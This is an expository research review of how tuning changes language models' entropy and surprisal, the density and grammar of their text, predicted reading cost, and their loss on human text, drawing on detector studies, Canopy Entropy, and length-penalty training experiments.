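Tuning changes how a model's entropy rate varies between its short and long answers. It is still unknown whether tuning also makes surprisal more or less even from one token to the next, because token-level studies compare machine text with human text, not a base model with its tuned version.

### Is machine text smoother or more jagged?

Most measurements of shape come from researchers who build detectors for machine text, and their results appear to conflict. Venkatraman, Uchendu and Lee (2023) found in *GPT-who* that machine text usually has a more even profile than human text, and *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* reports the same for essays by GPT-4 Turbo. Wang and colleagues found sharper local swings in machine text. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Detecting Subtle Differences between Human and Model Languages*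 that surprisal rises and falls more slowly in most of the machine text.

| | Scorer | Texts | Measured | Base models among the writers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatraman and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Four large collections, including news, essays and academic writing | Surprisal | Yes, but not matched with tuned versions |
| *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* | GPT-2 | 200 human essays and 200 by GPT-4 Turbo | Surprisal | No |
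| Xu and colleagues | GPT-2, Mistral 7B and a model of word pairs | Medical answers, stories and news by people, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Surprisal, rescaled within each text | No matched pair |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-2B-Base | Seven collections, with machine text from five tuned models | Entropy | No |

Both camps appeal to uniform information density, but the hypothesis supports neither argument. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* argues that models follow the principle too strictly and produce unnaturally flat profiles, while Wang and colleagues argue that people follow it and models don't. As Venkatraman and colleagues point out, the hypothesis is about how people arrange their own language and doesn't predict anything about machine text. They also warn that GPT-2's probabilities may be a poor substitute for human expectations, so human text that spreads information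 evenly for human readers could measure as uneven with GPT-2.

Venkatraman and colleagues measured the variance of surprisal and its average change between neighbouring tokens. Human articles generally scored higher on both and differed more from one another. One of their collections contains news articles by 19 generators, most of which, such as GPT-2 and XLNet, had no instruction or preference training. So tuning can't be the only reason machine text is more even.

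These overall scores distinguished human articles from machine articles only modestly. On that news collection, a classifier using the mean, the variance and the two step measures had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.65. The score rose to 0.88 when the researchers added the surprisals from the most even and least even 20-token stretches of each article. Adding randomly chosen stretches didn't help. The human and machine articles apparently differed more in these extreme stretches than in their overall evenness.

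The GPT-4 Turbo essays had lower mean surprisal as well as lower variance, so part of their extra evenness may result from the lower mean.

Xu and colleagues removed this complication by rescaling each text's surprisals to have the same mean and spread. They then applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into waves of different lengths. Low frequencies represent slow drifts over many tokens, and high frequencies represent rapid changes between neighbours. Rescaled texts of the same length have the same total variation, so a text with more low-frequency power has less rapid variation. Machine text had more low-frequency power than human text in most of the nine combinations of model and text type, but not in GPT-4's stories and news.

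Part of the difference in the medical answers comes from their first word. GPT-4 began 88 of its 150 answers with "Yes" or "No", and none of the human answers began that way. When Xu and colleagues removed those openings, the spectrum of GPT-4's answers moved closer to the human one.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether low-frequency power could identify the human text in a pair written to the same prompt. It did so in 61 to 72 percent of pairs for GPT-3, and in 85 to 95 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The three models differ in more than tuning, so this gap may not mean that heavier tuning makes the profile less human. The researchers also chose the scorer and the range of frequencies separately for each combination, which biases all these figures upward.

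### Peaks relative to the average

Wang and colleagues measured the prominence of each entropy peak in a text, meaning the peak's height above the higher of the two valleys beside it. They added up the prominences, divided by the number of tokens, and then divided by the text's mean entropy. The last step matters a lot. The table shows how well each measure separates machine text from human text. Each score is the chance that a random machine text looks more machine-like on that measure than a random human text, so guessing gives 0.5.

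| | Small base model as scorer | Each source model scoring its own text |
|---|---|---|
| Low mean entropy | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Large peaks | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Large peaks relative to mean entropy | 0.87 | 0.73 |

Peak size alone hardly distinguishes the two kinds of text. When the source model is the scorer, human text usually has the larger peaks. Machine text is more uneven mainly relative to its low average, and the low average alone accounts for most of the detection accuracy. Even the relative measure was close to chance (0.56) on short biomedical answers, where specialist terms give human text large swings too. Its score also depended on the scorer. For text by OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, it was 0.89 with the small Qwen model and 0.60 with the older Falcon 7B.

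Wang and colleagues also had OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct continue the same human openings with and without an instruction. The relative peaks were largest in the instructed continuations, smaller in the uninstructed ones and smallest in the human text. Because the same tuned model wrote both kinds of continuation, the difference between them reflects the instruction, not tuning.

The closest evidence to a test of tuning is a 2025 study by Shenzhi Wang and colleagues. It found that training with verifiable rewards raised entropy most at tokens where it was already high and left it nearly unchanged where it was low. That would make entropy more uneven from token to token in absolute terms. However, average entropy usually falls during such training, so the pattern may depend on the training recipe.

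### How can low variance and sharp peaks coexist?

Suppose that two five-token texts have the following entropies:

| | Entropies (bits) | Mean | Variance | Peak prominence per token | Prominence relative to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text C | 3, 6, 3, 6, 3 | 4.2 | 2.16 | 1.2 | 0.29 |
| Text D | 1, 3, 1, 3, 1 | 1.8 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.44 |

Text D has the lower variance and the smaller peaks, but its peaks are larger relative to its mean. It would therefore appear smoother in a study that reports variance and more jagged in one that reports relative prominence.

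The studies also measured different quantities. If a scorer samples a text from its own probabilities, the variance of surprisal across the text has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(s_t) = \text{Var}(H_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(s_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

The first part is the variation in entropy between positions. The second is the variation in surprisal at a single position across the possible next tokens. If the next token is equally likely to be any of four tokens, each has a surprisal of 2 bits, so the second part is zero there. Where one token is nearly certain, entropy is close to zero, but any other token would have a high surprisal.

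The formula doesn't hold exactly for human text, because people don't sample from the scorer, but the same distinction applies. Human writers sometimes choose an unlikely word where the scorer gave another word nearly all the probability. This causes a spike in surprisal but not in entropy. Tuned models seldom pick such words, so their text can have low surprisal variance even if its entropy varies widely between predictable stretches and places where many words are plausible. This would reconcile the detector studies, but none of them compared the variances of entropy and surprisal on the same texts.

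A direct test of tuning would give a base model and its tuned version the same prompts, score both sets of output with one separate model, and compare texts of equal length. It would also report evenness in absolute terms and relative to the mean.

### Canopy Entropy

Matched comparisons do exist for whole outputs. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, tested base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Like the branching factor, their measure treats a model's possible outputs as a tree, but it adds up the entropy along each path instead of averaging it. They call it Canopy Entropy:

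$$CE = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} H(Z_t \mid Z_{<t}, x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $Z_t$ is either the next token or the signal to stop, and $N$ is the step at which the model stops. The average is over prompts and outputs. Cheng and colleagues prove that this sum equals the joint entropy of an output's length and content $Y$, which splits into two parts:

$$CE = H(N, Y \mid X) = H(N \mid X) + H(Y \mid N, X)$$

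The proof treats every finished output as if it continued forever with stop signals. This endless sequence contains the same information as the output and its length together. By the chain rule, the sequence's entropy is the sum of the average entropies at each step, and every step after the first stop signal contributes zero.

For example, suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" half the time and stops. Otherwise it writes "No" and adds one of four equally likely reasons, all of the same length. The choice between "Yes" and "No" has 1 bit of entropy. The choice of reason has 2 bits but arises only half the time, so it adds 1 bit on average, and the Canopy Entropy is 2 bits. One bit comes from uncertainty about length, and the other from uncertainty about content once the length is known.

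Cheng and colleagues drew 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts in mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing. They sampled at temperature 1 from the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Tuning lowered the branching factor in all 12 combinations of model and task, by 6 to 82 percent, but lowered Canopy Entropy in only ten. Canopy Entropy barely changed in Qwen's stories and rose by 29 percent in Gemma's, even though the branching factor for Gemma's stories fell from 8.7 to 2.2. Longer stories would explain the rise, since dividing Canopy Entropy by the entropy per token implies that Gemma's average story grew from about 330 tokens to about 1,100.

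The increase for Gemma depends on the setup. It shrank to 4 percent, within the margin of error, when the researchers sampled each token from 5,000 candidates instead of 100. When each prompt included five short examples, tuned Gemma wrote shorter stories and had 46 percent less Canopy Entropy than the base model.

### Do longer answers carry more information per token?

For each prompt, Cheng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between output length and entropy rate. A positive value means that longer answers tend to have more entropy per token than shorter answers to the same prompt. The table gives the average correlation across prompts, first for the base model and then for the tuned one.

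| | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.02 → 0.09 | −0.27 → 0.38 | −0.13 → 0.23 |
| Coding | −0.41 → 0.61 | −0.38 → 0.26 | −0.27 → 0.40 |
| Sentence completion | 0.06 → 0.52 | −0.26 → −0.29 | −0.23 → 0.15 |
| Stories | −0.27 → 0.16 | −0.24 → −0.13 | −0.17 → −0.02 |

The correlation rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons and went from negative to positive in 8. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a base model's longer outputs become redundant, while a tuned model's stay informative.

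The rise after tuning is more robust than the negative correlation before it. With 5,000 candidate tokens, the correlation still rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but in five it was already positive before tuning. With five examples in the prompt, the correlation rose in nine comparisons, and in five it was already positive before tuning.

Base models' responses to bare prompts may explain some of the negative values. Cheng and colleagues describe "completion traps", in which a base model treats a request as unfinished text, adds a short fragment and stops. For example, when given a problem about an overworked student, base Llama added another question to the prompt instead of solving it. If such fragments have high entropy per token, they would produce a negative correlation even if longer answers were not redundant. The tuned models also received their prompts in chat format, so these comparisons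 measure the combined effect of tuning and its usual format.

A correlation also doesn't measure how much entropy the answers have. Gemma's tuned coding answers have a correlation of 0.40, but their branching factor is 1.04, or about 0.04 nats per token. The longer answers tend to have more entropy per token than the shorter ones, but both have very little.

The researchers then asked whether more entropy per token makes a model's answers differ more in meaning. They used a separate model to represent each output as a list of numbers, and measured semantic diversity as the average distance between outputs to the same prompt. In a regression that controlled for length and task, a one-standard-deviation increase in the entropy rate raised diversity by 0.69 units for base models and 2.01 for tuned ones on a log-odds scale, so the slope was nearly three times as steep after tuning. It was also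 about three to five times as steep in checks that used other representations of meaning, another measure of diversity or prompts with examples.

Cheng and colleagues interpret the steeper slope in tuned models as more efficient use of uncertainty. In a base model, much of the entropy may come from wording and stray continuations that don't change the meaning. But tuned models also have much lower entropy rates than base models. If semantic diversity rises quickly at low entropy rates and levels off at high ones, tuned models would have a steeper slope even if all models followed the same curve and were equally efficient. In the regression, tuned models also had lower estimated semantic diversity at an average entropy rate, so the steeper slope doesn't mean that their answers are more varied overall.

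### Why three trends point in different directions

Cao and colleagues found that entropy rises as base models generate text, while Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls in both base and tuned models. Cheng and colleagues found mostly negative correlations for base models and mostly positive ones for tuned models. These results are compatible because the studies measured different quantities under different sampling rules.

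| | Quantity | Tokens the model could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Average entropy at each position | All |
| Yang and colleagues | Branching factor for every five tokens | The most likely ones that together hold 90 percent of the probability |
| Cheng and colleagues | Correlation between an output's length and its average entropy | The 100 most likely |

The decline in branching factor that Yang and colleagues report is a strong tendency, but it can be reversed. It appears even after prompts of random characters, so it doesn't depend on meaningful content. More informative prompts change where the branching factor starts and how fast it falls, but it ends at roughly the same level. Surprising input can raise it again. In one experiment, a model received a task, a partial plan and a message about what had happened next. A message that part of the plan had failed raised the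 branching factor more than a message reporting normal progress, and so did random noise. The increase was smaller in more heavily tuned models.

The branching factor depends on the type of tuning. On exam questions, Llama models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 had a lower branching factor than ordinary tuned Llama models over the same number of tokens, even near the start, so their low average isn't due only to longer answers.

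A trend over position can differ from a trend over length. Suppose that half of a model's outputs have 100 tokens and half have 200, with these entropies in nats per token:

| | Short outputs | Long outputs | Average, tokens 1–100 | Average, tokens 101–200 | Correlation of length and rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 throughout | 2.0, then 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | Positive |
| Model B | 2.0 throughout | 1.0 throughout | 1.5 | 1.0 | Negative |

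Average entropy falls with position in both models. In model A, the long outputs become more predictable as they go on but still average 1.6 nats, more than the short ones. A tuned model can therefore have both a falling branching factor and a positive correlation. In model B, entropy stays constant within each output, and the average falls only because the high-entropy outputs end first. Some of the decline that Cheng and colleagues plot for base models may have the same cause, since their average at each position includes only outputs that have not yet ended.

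Cao and colleagues found a rise and Yang and colleagues found a fall, and the sampling rule explains most of this conflict. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 45 percent and a thousand others share the remaining 10 percent equally. The full entropy is 2.4 bits. If the model can choose only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability, the entropy is 1 bit. The cut-off removes the unlikely tokens from both the measurement and the text. Without it, this model would pick one of them about once every ten tokens, and the resulting errors could accumulate in the text that follows.

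Cheng and colleagues' check with 5,000 candidate tokens supports this explanation. For base Llama's stories, the larger candidate set raised the branching factor from 8.2 to 17.9 and changed the correlation between length and entropy rate from −0.24 to 0.20. When the model could pick unlikely tokens, its longer outputs tended to have higher entropy rates, as we would expect if some of them had derailed.

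The same check makes the positive correlations of tuned models harder to interpret. The correlation for tuned Llama's mathematics answers rose from 0.38 to 0.69 with the wider choice. The branching factor, which weights every output equally, rose only from 1.51 to 1.63, but a version that weights every token equally, and so counts long outputs more, rose from 1.76 to 4.95. Most likely, a few answers ran on for a very long time at very high entropy. A positive correlation can therefore mean that a model writes more when there is more to say, or that some of its answers turned into nonsense and failed to stop.

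## Can tuned text be predictable to the model and dense for the reader?

A tuned model can be almost certain of its next word when a person reading the text would not expect that word at all. Let $q$ be the probabilities that the model writes from and $r$ the probabilities that match a reader's expectations. The average surprisal of the model's text for that reader is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\,(-\log r(x)) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, r)$$

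$H(q)$ is the model's entropy, which tuning usually lowers. The divergence term grows as the model's word probabilities move away from the reader's expectations, and it has no upper limit. If tuning raises the divergence by more than it lowers the entropy, the text becomes harder for the reader to predict even though it is easier for the model to predict.

For example, suppose people finish the sentence "This assumption is ..." in one of four ways, and a base model has learned exactly how often they use each one. Suppose tuning then moves most of the model's probability to the rarest ending.

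| | "important" | "central" | "crucial" | "load-bearing" | Model's entropy (bits) | Reader's average surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1/2 | 1/4 | 15/64 | 1/64 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Tuned model | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 15/16 | 0.34 | 5.69 |

"Load-bearing" is an example of what users call "Claudish", the compressed English of Claude and other coding agents. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng explains that such expressions come from existing technical fields, and that Claude can draw on more of these fields than any one person can. Deng finds that people who work with the agents every day learn and start using the vocabulary. The divergence shrinks for these users, although the model hasn't changed.

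Language models also have much better memories than their readers. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025), an English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. A model can therefore complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", which many readers never knew or have forgotten. The paper is about models that predict human text, but a better memory should also matter when a model writes. The model can still easily predict a term it introduced thousands of words earlier, but the reader may have forgotten what the term means.

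A tuned model's probabilities are a poor guide to what a reader expects. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* compared tuned models with base models that predicted text equally well, and the tuned models fitted human reading times worse in 32 of 34 tests.

### Three meanings of "dense"

People who call AI writing dense may mean that its words are surprising, that it uses few words per idea, or that it relies heavily on nouns. These properties often occur together, but they don't have to. "The implementation of the policy was a success" has more nouns than "The policy worked", but it also has more words, most of them easy to predict. Cutting "that" from "knew that the answer was wrong" leaves the nouns unchanged but raises the average surprisal per word, if the total information stays the same.

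The best-known evidence of density in tuned models concerns grammar. For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took 12,000 human texts from genres such as news, fiction, academic writing and speech. They gave six models about 500 words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared the models' text with what the human author wrote next, counting 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber uses to distinguish kinds of writing.

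OpenAI's GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at 5.3 times the human rate, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) at 2.1 times the human rate. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 models showed similar patterns, while their base versions were much closer to the human rates. Model size mattered little. A classifier that had to identify the human author or one of the six models from these features was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for guessing. When it was wrong, it mostly confused two sizes of the same model.

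Reinhart and colleagues use "informationally dense" to describe the grammar of the tuned style. They did not measure surprisal or how many words the models needed to express an idea. Their vocabulary counts are more relevant to what readers expect. GPT-4o used "tapestry" in 23 percent of its texts and at 155 times the human rate overall. If surprisal is calculated from word frequency alone, each "tapestry" has about 7.3 bits more under human frequencies than under GPT-4o's.

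### Rare word pairs and missing words

The study by Clark and colleagues is more closely related to reading difficulty and includes much newer models. They tested 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small Llama and Olmo models, two of them base models.

The researchers collected three kinds of text. The 12 tuned models each held ten conversations with a simulated user, played by another Claude model. The nine larger models each looked for bugs in five public code repositories and discussed the fixes with a simulated owner. All 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments.

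Clark and colleagues counted pairs of adjacent words that never occur in a reference collection of human text. They also computed perplexity with a trigram model, which predicts each word mainly from the two before it. Other measures covered the distance between grammatically linked words and several constructions that tend to be hard to process:

| Construction | Example | Likely source of difficulty |
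|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | "the book the professor wrote" | No word marks the start of the clause |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader expects a noun |
| Inanimate subject with a verb for people or animals | "this asymmetry bites" | The subject can't literally do the action |

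Michaelov and Levy found that word-pair statistics, though they may seem a crude stand-in for a reader's expectations, fit reading times better than statistics for longer word sequences do. The researchers don't claim that readers use only word-pair statistics, and a rare pair can still be easy to understand from the wider context.

All nine larger models used more rare word pairs and more inanimate subjects than people did, though these two comparisons come only from essays. Most of them also used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and, in conversation, more relative clauses without "that". The human texts were film and television subtitles for chat, Stack Exchange posts for coding and 2,934 high-scoring student essays for the assignments. The students were in grades 6 to 12, and the models had no instruction to write like them. An experienced adult writer might also use more rare word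 pairs than a good student does.

Subject matter can affect the counts too, since a conversation about mortgages contains word pairs that are rare in film dialogue. To hold the content roughly constant, Clark and colleagues used a translation model to translate each sentence into Japanese and back. If a feature becomes less common after the round trip, the original model could probably have used other wording for the same content.

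For almost all the larger models, the round trip reduced rare pairs and trigram perplexity in all three settings. It also generally reduced nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that", and made relative clauses with "that" more common. So the models seem to leave out optional words. Stacked nouns and long dependencies mostly fell in chat and coding. In the essays, stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models, and dependencies stayed the same or got slightly longer.

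Some of these changes would probably occur in any author's text, because machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. Text from the Llama models and the Olmo base model changed little, so translation doesn't always have a large effect, but their wording may have been plainer to begin with. Putting the student essays through the same round trip would provide a better baseline.

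The best evidence that tuning matters comes from Olmo 3 7B. The effects on rare word pairs and perplexity were small or absent for the base model, larger for the Instruct version, and as large for the Think version as for the frontier models. Inanimate subjects and nouns used as verbs largely followed the same pattern.

It is less clear which part of the tuning is responsible. Instruct and Think are separate branches, so the increase from one to the other doesn't show the effect of adding a training stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Think's DPO stage used pairs of answers from a strong and a weak Qwen model. Its reinforcement learning used roughly 100,000 prompts, with rewards that came partly from automatic checks and partly from a language model's judgements.

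Newer models don't necessarily write denser text. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons on measures linked to difficulty. In eight of these, the 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap, even though the sample for each model was only ten conversations and five coding sessions.

### What does a length penalty do to grammar?

Clark and colleagues suspect that training with verifiable rewards favours compressed language, because it doesn't reward clarity and models have limited context. They consider preference training a less likely cause, since earlier research found that human feedback tends to reward longer answers. They couldn't observe frontier models in training, so they tested the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small tuned model from Alibaba.

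The model had to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Each event had two correct phrasings, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". In three of the four constructions used for training, one phrasing was a token shorter. In the fourth, a control, both had the same length. The reward for a sentence $y$ was

$$R(y) = c\,f - \lambda|y|$$

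Here $c$ is 1 if the sentence describes the event correctly and 0 if not, and $f$ is 1 if the sentence has the right format and 0 if not. The last term subtracts $\lambda$ for each of the sentence's $|y|$ tokens.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drew 16 sentences for each event and subtracted the group's average reward from each sentence's reward. It then made the sentences with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose all 16 are correct, half have 10 tokens and half have 11, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The rewards are 0.90 and 0.89, so the shorter sentences are 0.005 above average and the longer ones 0.005 below, a tiny difference that always favours the shorter ones.

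Some runs also had a KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. In those runs, the optimum for a short form $s$ and a long form $l$ that differ by $\Delta$ tokens is

$$\log\frac{q^*(s)}{q^*(l)} = \log\frac{p_0(s)}{p_0(l)} + \frac{\lambda\Delta}{\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the original model. This is the solution from the section on why tuning makes output more predictable, applied to two answers that differ only in length. It implies that a length penalty alone need not remove the effect of context. Suppose a model originally drops "that" 20 percent of the time before an unexpected clause and 60 percent of the time before an expected one. With the experiment's $\beta$ of 0.04, the formula gives these shares:

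| Length penalty $\lambda$ | "That" dropped before an unexpected clause | "That" dropped before an expected clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 24% | 66% |
| 0.03 | 35% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 95% |

The length penalty multiplies the odds of dropping "that" by the same factor in both contexts, so the model still drops it more often before the expected clause. The gap between the contexts narrows at the highest penalty only because both omission rates are approaching 100 percent. Without a KL penalty there is no such optimum, and the shift can continue as long as training does.

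Clark and colleagues trained 24 versions for 500 steps each, using three random seeds for each combination of four length penalties and the KL penalty on or off. With the KL penalty, the share of short forms rose gradually as the length penalty increased. Without it, every positive length penalty produced a nearly fixed preference, and the models used the short form more than 98 percent of the time in both trained constructions with an optional "that".

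With neither penalty, the preference for the short form ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the seed. A model can therefore settle on one form even when nothing rewards brevity. The length penalty made the direction of this preference consistent across seeds.

Under uniform information density (UID), whether it is better to include or drop "that" before a clause depends on how expected the clause is, so a fixed preference for either conflicts with UID. A model that always drops "that" produces the largest information peaks where people are more likely to include it.

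Dropping "that" can also briefly mislead a reader. In "knew the answer was wrong", a reader may first take "the answer" as what someone knew. Yoshida and colleagues found that surprisal from the smallest GPT-2 accounted for only about 19 percent of the human slowdown in sentences with this kind of ambiguity, and larger versions accounted for less. Average surprisal will therefore understate some of the difficulty missing words cause.

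The preference also spread beyond the training data, but mostly to similar constructions. The models became more likely to drop "that" after "sure" and "so", which closely resembles the training examples. Among four less similar constructions, only the possessive shifted, towards "the old house's roof" instead of "the roof of the old house", and only without the KL penalty. Passives and "in order to" did not change. The base model already nearly always preferred "all the cookies" to "all of the cookies", so that preference could hardly increase.

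The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without any instruction to write compactly, but not that this happened to Claude or GPT. Length penalties are common in research on reasoning models, and *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) calls them a primary strategy for making reasoning more efficient. But they take different forms. *Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from Mistral AI, uses one to signal that an answer is nearing the maximum length. That puts much less pressure on ordinary sentences than a penalty on every token.

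In Clark and colleagues' task, the short form also causes no loss of accuracy. In reasoning tasks, however, a model may need the extra words to reach the answer. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which a one-billion-parameter Llama model solved school mathematics problems under a length penalty. Its average response fell from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy from 54 to 36 percent. Developers therefore have reason to keep such penalties light. A light penalty might still remove words like "that", which seldom help a model reach the answer.

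Olmo 3 Think doesn't fit the theory well. Seven of its ten conversations ended because it reached the limit of 20,000 output tokens, which included its reasoning. So it doesn't appear to have been under strong pressure to be brief, yet its replies were as unusual as those of the frontier models. Broad technical vocabulary like that described by Deng could explain many rare word pairs without any length pressure, but not the missing "that".

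### Would people take longer to read it?

*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* compares predicted reading times for human and model text. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles in its own words, with the same facts and nothing added. They computed surprisal with OPT-125M, a small base model from Meta.

| | Human articles | Rewrites | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal per token | 2.95 | 2.76 | −6.5% |
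| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 | +6.1% |
| Average word frequency | 0.0073 | 0.0067 | −7.6% |
| Number of words | 511 | 496 | −2.7% |
| Predicted time per word (ms) | 229.9 | 233.4 | +1.6% |
| Predicted total time (s) | 117.1 | 115.6 | −1.2% |

The rewrites used words that were rarer than those in the originals but easier to predict from context. This may explain why the larger models' text scored as less predictable than human essays under Clark and colleagues' trigram model, which ignores the wider context, while model text usually scores as more predictable than human text under GPT-2 and similar scorers. No study has yet tested this by applying both kinds of scorer to the same texts.

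Surprisal per word might have fallen less than surprisal per token, because longer and rarer words often split into more tokens.

The longer reading times are predictions, not measurements of people reading these articles. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that processes a whole paragraph at once, to predict the total time people spend looking at each word. They trained it on reading times, averaged over many readers, for nearly 79,000 words from *Guardian* articles, an Agatha Christie novel and short encyclopedia texts. On passages from a separate eye-tracking study, the model's estimate of a text's average time per word was off by about 16 milliseconds, or 8 percent.

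The difference between the human articles and the rewrites is only 3.5 milliseconds per word. Averaging over 496 pairs removes much of the random error, so a difference this small can still be statistically reliable, but any systematic error would remain. If the model overestimates the time people need for long words in very predictable contexts, it will do so in nearly every rewrite. The researchers couldn't check for this directly because all the model's training and test passages were human-written.

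The rewrites had a longer predicted reading time per word but fewer words, so their predicted total time was slightly shorter. Multiplying the averages gives about 3 percent more letters in the rewrites than in the originals, and a predicted time per letter about 4 percent lower. The increase in time per word could therefore come largely from longer words. Consistent with this, pairs with a larger increase in word length also tended to have a larger increase in predicted time per word, with a rank correlation of 0.59.

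Eye movements also can't show whether a reader understood the text. A person might read "this asymmetry bites" quickly without knowing what it means. *EMTeC* (2024) is a collection of eye movements recorded on machine-generated texts, so measuring how people read such text is feasible. A direct test would have people read matched answers from a base model and its tuned version, and answer questions to check what they understood.

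## Do tuned models lose the ability to predict human text?

A tuned model that writes more predictably than people do may have lost part of what it learned in pretraining, or it may only be using that learning differently. Li and colleagues argue that tuning reduces a model's "world modelling", by which they mean its ability to predict what comes next in an arbitrary document, not an inner model of physical reality. A model could explain the tides well and still be bad at predicting how a fishing blog will phrase its next sentence.

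The statement that tuned models lose world modelling can therefore stand for claims of very different strength:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Tuned models predict human text worse by default | Higher log loss than the base version on the same human text |
| The ability is hard to recover | A gap that remains after a better prompt or plenty of further training on ordinary text |
| Knowledge of the world is gone | Facts or patterns that the base model can use and that no prompt, probe or light retraining brings out of the tuned one |

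There is strong evidence that tuned models predict human text worse. There is much less evidence that the ability is hard to recover, and almost none that knowledge is gone.

### Log loss on human text

Li and colleagues measured the perplexity of the base and RLHF versions of Llama 2 and the first OLMo on nine collections of text. Three were typical pretraining material (Wikipedia, a general web crawl and scientific papers), and two were news and papers newer than the models. The other four were a set of instructions with answers and three sets of chats with assistants. Perplexity was consistently higher after tuning, even on the chats.

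A tuned model can become a better assistant while getting worse at predicting whole chats, even though it trains on similar conversations. Preference training moves probability towards the better answers, while a collection of chats contains good and bad ones. The collection also contains the users' messages, which developers usually leave out of the training objective.

Later models show the same rise, including the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models that Cao and colleagues tested. Most of these tests give the tuned model plain text without the chat format it was tuned on, so the missing format could cause the rise. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, come closer to a fair test. They gave tuned models a conversation in chat format with an instruction to continue it as the human user, and gave base models the bare conversation.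 They measured perplexity on what the person actually wrote next. The table shows some of the results, with the base model first.

| | Reddit discussions | People chatting with an AI | Two people planning a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 → 13.4 | 3.6 → 4.1 | 10.9 → 12.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 → 23.2 | 4.3 → 5.3 | 12.5 → 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 → 32.2 | 3.8 → 5.9 | 12.3 → 57.3 |
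| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 → 86.0 | 3.8 → 6.4 | 11.9 → 144.0 |

Perplexity rose in all 30 comparisons across six model pairs and five collections, so a missing instruction can't explain the whole gap, at least for conversation. But the size of the rise varies widely. On Reddit, it is a third of a bit per token for Mistral and 2.7 bits for Qwen3. Sui also found that tuning barely changed how well Mistral Small predicted human fiction, so a model can apparently become a usable assistant and still predict human text almost as well as before.

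The Qwen3 figures may exaggerate the loss. Tuned Qwen3 normally writes a passage of reasoning before its reply, so it may assign a very low probability to the first token of a human message placed directly after the prompt. In a short message, one such token can raise the average surprisal a lot.

In the trip-planning data, tuned models seem to have treated the simulated user's private list of preferences as instructions to carry out, which may be another reason for the gap. In one example, the other person opened by asking how the user was. The real user replied, "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." The base model's reply was similar, but the tuned model replied that it was in town for the day and wanted places with outdoor seating that were careful about COVID. Tuned models included 2.8 to 6.6 preferences in an average message, compared with 0.9 for people. Treating the list as instructions makes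 a model predict small talk poorly, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to predict it.

For ordinary documents, the best recent figures come from text compression. A model that predicts a text well can compress it into fewer bits. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) rates open models by how well they compress text relative to the computation they use. Its test data included books, web pages, code and published papers, with 1,024 tokens from each text. Seed-OSS-36B scored 0.1763 before tuning and 0.1600 after. Both versions presumably need the same computation per token, so by the paper's formula, this drop corresponds to a rise in log loss from 2.61 to about 3.20 bits per token.

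The developers of Seed-OSS also released a base model pretrained without synthetic instruction data. By the same conversion, including that data changed log loss by only about 0.002 bits, so instruction data did almost no harm when mixed with ordinary text in pretraining. Yuan and colleagues attribute the larger drop to more advanced reinforcement learning, partly because newer models such as Qwen3 show larger drops than older ones. This is plausible, but the comparison does not separate Seed-OSS's tuning stages, and model families differ in many other ways.

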